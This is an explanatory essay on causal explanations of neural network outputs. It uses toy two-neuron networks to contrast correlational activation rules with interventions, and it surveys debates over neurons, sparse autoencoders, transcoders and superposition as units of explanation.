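# Causal Explanations of Neural Network Decisions: Activation Rules and Feature Interactions

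## What makes an explanation of a network's output causal

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a long series of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. Programmers choose the form of these steps, but most of the numbers in them, called weights, come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody designs the finished program in detail, so anyone who wants to know why it gave a particular output has to investigate it as a biologist investigates an organism.

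An explanation of a network's output is causal if it names things that made a difference to that output, so that changing them would have changed it. It is mechanistic if those things are parts inside the network and the explanation also covers how they acted on one another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations. The term first came up in work on vision models, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), and the idea behind it comes from the philosophy of science. The activity is older than the term, and in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include in its history attempts in the early 1990s to turn small recurrent networks into finite-state automata, simple machines that step between a fixed number of states.

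### The parts of a network

A neuron, the smallest unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice of function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron is "on", or active, when its activation is above zero. A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel and take their inputs from earlier layers. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations depend on the network's input.

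Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. That running list is the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Two sorts of component do this. An attention head moves information between positions: at each position it adds in a weighted average of material from other positions, with weights that depend on the text. An MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and passes the stream through a wide layer of neurons and back. Since each component only adds to the stream, its state after layer L is a sum:

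stream after layer L = input vector + (Attn 1 + MLP 1) + … + (Attn L + MLP L)

Here Attn 1 is the total contribution of the attention heads in layer 1, and so on. Barez and colleagues leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, to simplify the formula. The sum is convenient for causal work because a researcher can remove a single term, recompute everything that comes after it and see how the output changes. At the end, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token. An image classifier has one logit for each class.

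A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that represents a property of the input or of the coming output. It can be a single neuron, but it is often a mixture of many, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because of superposition (the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons). Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition. A feature's activation must both predict the presence of a concept and affect behaviour related to it, so a direction that merely correlates with a concept is only a candidate feature.

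### Mechanisms and the test for a cause

Philosophers of science describe a mechanism by its parts, their interactions, and the organisation that lets them produce a phenomenon together. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, apply this description to language models and take their notion of cause from the philosopher James Woodward. On this interventionist view, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all other variables stay fixed. Causation runs one way, so if X causes Y, intervening on Y does not change X. Woodward also requires the intervention on X to be surgical, meaning that it changes Y only through the change in X.

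In a network, an intervention consists in overwriting an internal value during a run and letting the rest of the network recompute. A very small network is enough to show why this matters. It has one input x, which is either 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, which both copy x. The output is

y = 1·h1 + 0·h2

and the network assigns class 1 when y is above 0.5. On every input h1 and h2 are on together or off together, and y is 1 exactly when they are on. The correlation between h1 and y is perfect, and so is the correlation between h2 and y. Someone with nothing but a record of activations could write down the rule "if h1 and h2 are on, then class 1", and no new input would ever break it.

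When x = 1, setting h2 to 0 leaves the output at 1·1 + 0·0 = 1. Setting h1 to 0 instead changes the output to 1·0 + 0·1 = 0, which changes the class. The rule is true of the data because h2 gets its value from the same source as h1, but it is wrong to include h2 in the mechanism, since h2 doesn't affect the output.

More data would not have fixed this. The cases that tell h1 and h2 apart are those with one on and the other off, and the network never produces them on its own. A different network with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would leave exactly the same record of activations and outputs. (With two neurons one can of course just look at the weights. In a large network a neuron acts on the output through many later layers, and its outgoing weights alone do not settle what its net effect will be.)

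### Causes in the model and causes in the world

A causal claim about a network's output is a claim about the network. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, imagines a job applicant, Nora, whom a company rejects because a deep network predicts from her CV that she will perform badly. One causal explanation might be that her ethnicity, as one of the input features, lowered her score. If so, changing only this input would raise the score. We can't infer from this whether ethnicity affects how well anyone does the job, because the causal claim would still be true if the network had learned a prejudice or a coincidence from the company's old hiring records.

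A feature can cause a network's output without causing what the output describes. CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet, will classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it, although the label doesn't make anything a phone. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, use this case to argue for examining a model's internals. They argue that a map highlighting the label as important does not explain why CLIP relies on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who examined the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to predict.

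### What a correlation leaves out

Many popular tools for explaining networks only identify correlations. Kasirzadeh puts feature-importance scores, saliency maps (pictures that highlight influential pixels) and rule extraction in the correlational group, and classifies causal and counterfactual explanations separately. The grouping is a bit coarse, since a saliency map does use the network's sensitivity to each pixel, but this sensitivity does not show how later layers use the pixels' contributions. Barez and colleagues also note that different attribution methods can produce very different results for the same prediction, and that some produce much the same result when the model's parameters change.

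Probes have a similar problem. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. Its success shows only that the activations contain that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough apparatus, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word. In the two-neuron network, a probe on h2 would recover the class with 100% accuracy.

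Millière and Buckner take three criteria for an activation to represent a property from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activation to misrepresent the property. h2 meets the first criterion but not the second, while h1 meets all three. To show that h1 can misrepresent the property, we can set it to 1 by hand when x = 0. The output is then 1, as if the input had been 1. Doing the same to h2 doesn't change the output.

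### A definition with four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to define exactly which explanations belong to the field. They count an explanation as part of mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A "model-level" explanation concerns the network itself, which for a language model is the function from a text to probabilities for the next token. It does not cover the software around the network, which picks tokens, calls tools or combines several models. Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, does not count as a model-level explanation either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this condition is partly an accident of how the field grew, and that it has a drawback, because people deal with whole systems and a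 model-level explanation may not carry over to those systems.

An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, not to fictions that only help with prediction. Neurons and weights certainly exist, but explanations usually refer to features, whose existence is harder to establish. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves compare features to subatomic particles, which researchers have to posit before they can discover them.

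A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from input to output without gaps. A statistical explanation, by contrast, requires only that X shifts the probability of Y, a condition h2 easily meets. A telic explanation appeals to a purpose, such as saying that a heart is for pumping blood, and a nomological explanation appeals to a general law. A causal explanation must also be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could show it to be wrong. For example, setting h2 to 0 falsifies the claim that "h2 helps to produce class 1".

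The same paper also sets a standard called explanatory faithfulness, which requires more than getting the outputs right. It formally defines this standard as the intermediate values in the explanation closely matching the network's activations, layer by layer, on the data in question. That definition seems too weak. The explanation "h1 copies x, h2 copies x, and y is on when both are on" matches the network's intermediate values on every input but is still wrong about h2. In their discussion, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a stronger version, which requires the explanation's causal structure to match the model's at each stage. Only the stronger version rules out this explanation, and checking whether an explanation meets it requires interventions.

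### Borrowing from the life sciences

Biologists and neuroscientists have long explained complicated systems that nobody designed, and several philosophers argue that their methods also apply to neural networks. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes three of these methods. Decomposition breaks the system's behaviour into sub-functions. Localisation identifies the part that performs each sub-function. Recomposition rebuilds the system from the resulting account to test whether the account works. Kästner and Crook propose a similar approach and contrast it with what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers apply a separate tool to each question about each decision and never learn how the system works as a whole.

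Both papers rely on the same study of curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1, by Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues. The circuit (a subset of a network's components and connections that produces a behaviour) spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. The researchers synthesised images that activate each neuron as strongly as possible, sorted the neurons into families by what those images looked like, and followed the connection weights backwards from the curve neurons. They concluded that neurons that respond to small striped patches feed neurons for lines and early curves, which in turn feed neurons for full curves.

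The "curve" neurons' responses to synthetic stimuli did not depend on colour or on whether the shape was filled, which is evidence against the rival hypothesis that they respond to a handful of particular curved objects. For the recomposition, a team member then set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the account. This network's responses to the same stimuli closely resembled those of InceptionV1.

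Kästner and Crook regard the last step as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. It is strong evidence that the described algorithm is enough to produce curve detection. However, it does not intervene on InceptionV1 itself, and two different mechanisms can give similar responses. A coincidence is unlikely here because the researchers had read the structure off the real weights before they copied it.

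One objection to this programme is that networks are not proper mechanisms. On a strict view, a mechanistic explanation must include every relevant physical part, but a network is an abstract specification that a computer carries out as matrix multiplications, usually with no physical object that corresponds to a given neuron. Rabiza answers that an account of a network is a "mechanism sketch", which leaves out physical detail on purpose. This seems fine for explaining outputs, because whether y changes when h1 goes to 0 does not depend on which chip runs the multiplication.

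A more practical worry is that large networks have too many parameters to inspect one by one. GPT-3, from 2020, already had 175 billion. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers look for patterns that involve many parameters and recur across the network, and that how far a given network can be broken down into such patterns is an empirical question. They are also more hopeful about networks than about brains, because researchers have a network's complete wiring and can perform any experiment on it with arbitrary precision.

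### Could the useful explanations be non-causal?

Grimsley disputes that last point in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that causal explanation of deep networks is likely to be impossible. Grimsley starts from two experiments on attention weights, which many people had used as explanations because they seem to show which words mattered. In one, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace changed the attention weights in a network that scores film reviews so that they fell on a word like "was" instead of one like "waste". The score stayed the same. Grimsley agrees that attention is not an explanation but thinks the experiments prove less than they appear to. A proper test, Grimsley argues, would hold the network's other variables fixed, but with so many interconnected nodes the value of one "cannot be disentangled" from the rest.

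Networks of the usual kind allow interventions that are perhaps as clean as any in science, because computation within a single pass runs in one direction. If a researcher overwrites a neuron in layer 10, the activations in layers 1 to 9 and the other neurons in layer 10 stay the same. Any later change therefore comes through that neuron, which is what Woodward means by a surgical intervention. The researcher can also freeze chosen later activations to isolate one path.

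Grimsley's second argument, which holds up better, is that a complete list of causal relations among the nodes would be far too long for a person to take in. That is true, but it does not show that the relations cannot be established, since each can be tested. The problem is that there are too many causal facts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, and so "not just any causal explanation will be apt". According to *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, one can walk through every operation in a network and still not know whether it treats all groups fairly. Researchers need a coarser description whose parts still pass the intervention test, and the theory of causal abstraction specifies when a description meets that requirement.

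Another point in Grimsley's favor is that even a perfectly surgical intervention can put the network into a state that no real input would produce. A changed output may then show only that the intervention disrupted the network. Millière and Buckner therefore ask that an intervention's effects fit the hypothesis being tested and not be explainable as mere disruption.

Grimsley concedes that the non-causal explanations offered so far fail. In one example, a network plays the video game Frogger and a second network generates reasons for its moves. The second network was trained on human players' remarks about their own play, so its reasons sound plausible but have no connection to what happened inside the first network.

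Kasirzadeh has the better case for the non-causal side. The argument, which goes back to *Mathematical decisions and non-causal elements of explainable AI* (2019), is that a learning algorithm's outputs are partly explained by the mathematical facts that define it, including facts about what its training minimises. Mathematical facts can explain without being causes. For example, the law of large numbers helps explain why an insurer with more policyholders is less likely to fail, but a theorem is not an event that causes anything. In the same way, the fact that the network minimises a certain loss (its measure of error in training) partly explains why Nora's application failed, and with different mathematical assumptions the outcome might have been different.

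The choice of loss function can be a cause of a network's outputs, since retraining with a different one may change them, but this cause lies in the training and not in the run. The theorems are not causes in this sense. They still seem to explain something, but too little for the present purpose. In the two-neuron network, any pair of weights that add up to 1 gives zero error on the data. The fact that training minimised the error explains why the output is 1 when x is 1, but not whether h1 or h2 carries the signal, because both possibilities are equally optimal. Someone who wants to know which part to change needs the causal account.

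### Activation rules and feature interactions

Causal accounts of an output can take several forms. Two of them, activation rules and feature interactions, have long histories outside mechanistic interpretability. An activation rule is an if-then statement that links a set of active or inactive units to another unit's activity or to the network's decision, such as "if h1 and h2 are on, then class 1". A feature interaction is the difference between the joint effect of two or more features and the sum of their separate effects. Both are correlational when researchers derive them from records of activations alone.

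Four tiny networks show what is missing. In each, h1 and h2 copy the same input as before, and only the output formula differs. The interaction in the last column is the output with both neurons on, minus the output with only h1 on, minus the output with only h2 on, plus the output with both off.

| Output y | Both on | h1 set to 0 | h2 set to 0 | Both off | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
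| h1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| half of h1 + half of h2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 + h2, capped at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the "both on" and "both off" columns occur in the data, and the four networks give the same outputs in those columns. The rule "if h1 and h2 are on, then class 1" holds in all four, but it describes the mechanism of only the third.

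A rule that joins its conditions with "and" is causal only if it meets two requirements. On an input where the rule applies, switching off any one of the units it names must undo the conclusion. On an input where those units would be off, switching them all on by hand must bring the conclusion about. The rule for the first network fails the first requirement for h2. The rule for the fourth network fails it for both neurons because they are redundant causes, each sufficient for the conclusion, so the correct rule joins them with "or".

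Measuring an interaction requires the two middle columns, which come from runs where a researcher has set one feature and left the other alone. Statistics on the natural data cannot replace these runs. A regression would estimate the interaction from the product h1·h2, but if the two neurons are always both 0 or both 1, the product always equals both h1 and h2, so the regression cannot separate the interaction from each neuron's own effect. Explaining the mechanism behind a measured interaction also requires finding where the features combine. In the third network, they combine at an output neuron with a threshold that neither input can pass alone.

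In the second network, whether h1 and h2 interact depends on whether the output under study is the score or the class. Each neuron adds 0.5 to the score y whatever the other does, so their interaction on the score is 0. But the network assigns class 1 only when y is above 0.5, which requires both neurons. Measured on the decision (1 for class 1, 0 otherwise), the interaction is therefore 1, and the "and" rule passes its test.

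## Choosing the output to explain and the units to explain it in

When two neurons each added half to the score, they interacted in their effect on the class but not in their effect on the score. So even in a tiny network, the list of causes depends on which output is being explained. Language models leave more room for choice, because they produce many outputs at every step. Meta's Llama 3.1 models produce about 128,000 logits, which a researcher has to turn into one number before measuring what any part of the model contributes to it.

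### The output measure

The output to explain is usually a logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so a difference of 2 means that the model gives the first answer about 7.4 times the probability of the second, regardless of the other tokens' logits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to study how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, with pairs such as "is" and "are" as the two answers. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the explanation excludes neurons that merely make a verb likely at this point and keeps those that favour the singular or the plural.

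A word's probability depends on the logits of all the other words. A neuron that raises the logit of "was" lowers the probability of "is" but doesn't change the logit difference between "is" and "are". Probabilities also flatten out near 0 and 1. If there are only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 takes the first answer from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 6 to 8 takes it from 99.75% to 99.97%. If a researcher measures probabilities on prompts where the model is confident, most neurons will appear to have little effect.

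The predicted class, or the single most likely token, is an even cruder output to explain. Removing a component may never change the answer, even if that component provides half of the support for it. But people usually care about the answer, so it makes sense to use logits to find the important components and then check whether changing them changes the answer.

Some prompts have no natural second answer. For questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues explain the sum of the five highest logits. This is convenient but a bit odd, since a neuron that raised every logit by the same amount would score well without changing the probabilities.

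### The contrast input

A cause makes a difference relative to some alternative, so the researcher also has to choose an alternative to the input. Take the unfinished sentence "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like". Arora and colleagues pair it with "The athlete that the manager", which should continue with "likes". They estimate each neuron's contribution to the logit difference between the two verbs as, roughly,

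contribution = (activation on the original − activation on the contrast) × (change in the logit difference per unit of activation)

Suppose one neuron encodes whether "athlete" is singular or plural. Its activation is the same on both inputs, so the first factor is 0, which makes the neuron's contribution 0. The neuron may strongly promote "likes", the wrong verb here, but this comparison can't show that.

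If the prompt stays the same but the contrast changes to "The athletes that the managers", the right verb is still "like". The neuron for "athlete" then gets a score that reflects its effect, and neurons that carry the number of "managers" get 0. A researcher can use the first contrast to study how the model takes the verb's number from the nearer noun, and the second to study whether the farther noun interferes. The two explanations may identify entirely different neurons for the same word after the same prompt, and both may be correct. Neither explains how the model chose a verb rather than another kind of word, because a verb can follow all three inputs.

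Much real text has no matched sentence available. Arora and colleagues handle this "unpaired" case by setting the activation on the contrast to zero in the formula, so that everything active on the prompt can count. When they test a circuit, they replace the activations outside it with averages over a dataset, because zeros can put a network into states that no real text produces. But averages can still carry information about the task. If every sentence in the dataset calls for a verb, a neuron that signals "a verb comes next" stays near its normal value when replaced by its average, and so becomes part of the background.

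### One decision or a general behaviour

An explanation of one decision needs one input and may hold only for that input. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* illustrates this risk with a feature for Polish surnames, which may help activate a later feature on one prompt but might be active on other prompts where the later feature is inactive.

An explanation of a behaviour needs a set of inputs. For each of four sentence templates, Arora and colleagues select neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and test them on 40 others. Testing on new sentences guards against selecting neurons that mattered by chance, but the new sentences follow the same templates, so the result applies only to agreement in those constructions. Averaging over inputs also gives a low score to a neuron that is decisive on only three inputs in 300, although an explanation of any of those three decisions would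 need to include it.

### Units that come with the network

Attention heads and whole layers are part of the architecture, so researchers don't have to construct them. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers, few enough to test one at a time, and early circuit studies worked at this level. But explanations in terms of heads and layers lose detail. Each MLP layer in that model contains 14,336 neurons and takes part in many behaviours, so a researcher who learns that layer 20 matters knows where to look but very little about what happens there.

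Neurons come for free as well. Each neuron in an MLP has an activation h and a fixed output vector w, and the layer adds

h1·w1 + h2·w2 + … + hn·wn

to the residual stream. The sum is exact, so an account in terms of neurons leaves out nothing that the layer contributed. In most current models a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a "gate" and an "up" value, and it can be negative. The neuron then adds the opposite of its vector. Some researchers therefore treat a neuron's positive and negative sides, which they call poles, as two units.

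A drawback of using neurons as units is that one neuron may do several unrelated things. Neurons also exist only in MLP layers, so breaking up the residual stream or an attention head's output requires other units.

### Superposition and learned features

For several years most of the field regarded neurons as the wrong units. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural computational unit of a network but not a natural one for human understanding. The problem is that many neurons respond to a mix of different inputs, a property researchers call polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, its most popular explanation.

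A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only feature A is active, with strength 1, reading the activations along A's direction gives 1, and reading them along B's or C's gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. The network has then recovered the values of three features from two numbers. When A and B are both active with strength 1, the reading for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together, which is plausible for language because a specific topic such as Polish surnames appears in few texts.

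With three features and two neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature. If large models work this way, a list of active neurons doesn't identify individual features, which have to be found another way. However, polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, don't prove superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons. A network could have no more features than neurons and store them in orthogonal directions that don't line up with individual neurons, and every neuron would then look polysemantic.

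A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It turns a vector of activations x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from the list:

f = ReLU(W·(x − b) + c)

x ≈ b′ + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fm·dm

Training adjusts W, the offsets b, b′ and c, and the vectors d so that the rebuilt x is accurate while few of the f's are active. As *Methodological disaster zone* explains, each vector d is then a candidate feature direction, and f measures how strongly each feature is active. Anthropic started with a one-layer model and moved on in 2024 to Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized production model at the time. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found that most learned features were spread over many neurons, as expected from superposition, though it could not rule out that noise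 in training had caused this spread.

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Researchers use transcoders to trace paths from feature to feature. Because a transcoder's weights are the same on every input, researchers can also use them to support general claims, such as which earlier features can ever activate a later one.

Both methods rely on an approximation to get their units. The part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct becomes an error term that nobody can interpret. A broad feature may split into narrow ones, or a narrow feature may absorb some of a broad feature's cases, so that the broad feature is inactive where it should be active.

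A more basic doubt is whether SAE features belong to the network at all. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. An automatic pipeline rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so the interpretability must come from the text and the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of the SAE at random values in three ways and found that these baselines matched fully trained SAEs on all the standard metrics. On artificial data with known features, trained SAEs often failed to recover those features even when they reconstructed the data well. Good scores on the standard metrics are therefore not evidence that SAE features are real, although they may be.

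Explaining an output in terms of directions also assumes that each direction represents one thing. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that steer towards different tasks separately but towards an unrelated task when summed. If a direction represented one property, doubling it would give more of that property. Anthropic accepted in a 2024 note that researchers would be "back to the drawing board" if representations turned out not to be linear in this sense. Starting over may be premature, since Hewitt searched for vectors with this behaviour and they could be unlike anything the model produces on its own. Still, the results weaken any inference from "this direction steers the model towards X" to "this direction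 represents X", for neurons' output vectors as much as for SAE features.

### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead of the activations. Researchers write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, trained so that most of them can be removed on any one input without changing the output much. The resulting units are pieces of computation, and they can cover both attention and MLP layers. Finding them requires another training run, in which researchers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for fewer active units, and they still have to work out what each unit does.

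Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that a recent version of the method, VPD, found fewer live components in MLP layers than there were neurons. If the layers held far more features than neurons, as superposition implies, one would expect more components. Linsefors believes that something like superposition does occur in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. In the Llama model above, about 460,000 neurons write into a stream of only 4,096 numbers. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would add more noise than the network could tolerate, and that error correction would probably use more resources than superposition saved.

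### How many neurons an explanation needs

The renewed interest in neurons owes a lot to a comparison by Arora and colleagues, who argue that earlier tests used the wrong numbers as "neurons". Those tests used the coordinates of an MLP's output vector, which the layer computes by mixing the activations of all its neurons. No nonlinear function acts on these coordinates individually, so little in training would align features with them. A nonlinear function does act on each neuron individually before the mixing.

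The team ranked candidate units in Llama 3.1 8B by estimated contribution to the logit difference. To measure faithfulness, they replaced all but the top units with averages and checked how much of the difference remained. To measure necessity, they replaced only the top units and checked how much of the difference was lost. Circuits made of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

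SAE features still did somewhat better than neurons when contributions were estimated with integrated gradients, the standard method. It moves a neuron's value in small steps from the contrast to the original and averages the slope of the output along the way, which is slow, and noisy in deep networks. An alternative, RelP, freezes the nonlinear steps at their values on the current input, so that one backward pass gives all the slopes. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and necessity, on a par with SAE features, although the SAE circuits were allowed to include their error terms. The ranking of neurons is an estimate, but the scores come from interventions on the original model, so this is good evidence that a few neurons are enough, at least for one grammatical behaviour.

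The same method returned 257 neurons for the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The team picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group changed the model's top answer in the expected direction for every group except "state", which left it unchanged. When the team suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for instance, the model named capitals of other states. These are real interventions, but the team selected the neurons by their descriptions and chose a separate strength for each group, so the six-group explanation covers much less than the full 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

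The results differ for a whole model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. On each run they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons are already sparse in practice.

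inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise. The share of neurons a model needs does fall with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the models grow faster than the share falls, so the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rises in the three other dense families tested (those without experts), by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.1. In Goodfire's own test model, one expert is always on, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. Counting it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, though it needs only 12% if one ranks all of them together.

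The counts of 200 and 286,000 neurons are compatible because they refer to different outputs. The 200 account for a logit difference between two forms of a verb, while the 286,000 keep the model's predictions nearly intact for any next token on ordinary text. Calling an explanation "sparse" therefore means little without specifying the output measure. The neurons that Tigges and colleagues zeroed might also matter more than their small effect on the loss suggests. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a network designed to have cleaner neurons, in which Anthropic came to suspect that some superposition had survived in the smaller activations.

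### Whether a neuron has one role

A small circuit helps little if its neurons do something different on every input. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the curve-detector study who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons don't. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

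Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata explains neurons that look mixed by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses out of earlier ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy" and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The last response has an obvious origin if you follow the neuron through training, but someone who looks only at the finished neuron could fairly call it a second job. Cammarata says that the percentage depends on such decisions and on the threshold for weak activations, and that nobody should be too confident in it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* promises a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

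Tigges and colleagues avoid some of this by defining a neuron's role through its connections. They trace which earlier neurons drive each strong activation and which later neurons it affects, then use these connections to group the activations into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect.

One can also define a neuron's role by its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active in text about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it promotes the token "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across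 most layers. They checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving neurons' outputs to other layers.

Reading a neuron's output this way depends on the J-lens, a method that uses averaged gradients to estimate which words an internal vector makes more likely later on. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some text positions corrupts the average. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as polysemantic because they contribute to different features in different contexts. The 1% figure doesn't refute them, because it concerns concepts contributed at once, and a neuron could contribute to different features in different contexts but rarely contribute two concepts in the same one.

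Facts are harder to trace to single neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be readable from the neurons even if no single neuron stores it.

### How well descriptions predict firing

If someone can state a neuron's role in a sentence, that sentence should predict when the neuron is active. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write such descriptions, and a second model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. The description "Colorado" would pass it both for a neuron that responds to Colorado and for one that responds to the whole of the Rocky Mountains. Only near misses, such as passages about the Rockies outside Colorado, would separate the two neurons.

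In their harder simulation test, they removed a neuron, substituted activations that a model had guessed from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, the substitutes repaired 73% of the recoverable damage. This intervention is evidence that the descriptions capture most of what a neuron's strong activations do. Given a description, the judge model could also write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

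All of this depends on which texts are tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the same tests run on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, "glitch" tokens that cause strange behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. This is reasonable, because a description that works on ordinary web text may fail on the inputs whose surprising outputs need explaining. inneratom-ai cautions that in two mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons looked unusually selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

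### Whether superposition was a mistake

Cammarata goes further and says the field misread its original evidence. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The first published example of superposition was a circuit in the same network in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. The theory requires a later neuron to recover the car feature from that combination, but Cammarata, who helped find the circuit, says none does.

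Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size. Almost no neurons in the old network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new one's. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, each neuron in the smaller versions covered a broader category, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. This is the most interesting part of the argument, because superposition predicts more mixing in smaller networks. But the judgements of interpretability are Cammarata's own, and an image classifier has far less to store than a language model.

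Other researchers were less impressed. According to *MIT Technology Review*, as cited in the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a big update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton could be right even if every neuron had a clear label, since labels for individual neurons do not explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

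### Which units for which purpose

Heads and layers, with a matched contrast and a logit difference, are still the best starting point for finding roughly where a behaviour happens. Running the same prompt with a second contrast takes little extra work and shows which parts of the result depend on the comparison.

A researcher explaining a particular decision in an MLP layer should now try neurons first. Neurons need no training and leave no error term, and they gave circuits as small as those from SAE features on the one behaviour where Arora and colleagues compared the two directly. Anyone who uses learned features instead should show that those features outperform both neurons and a randomised SAE.

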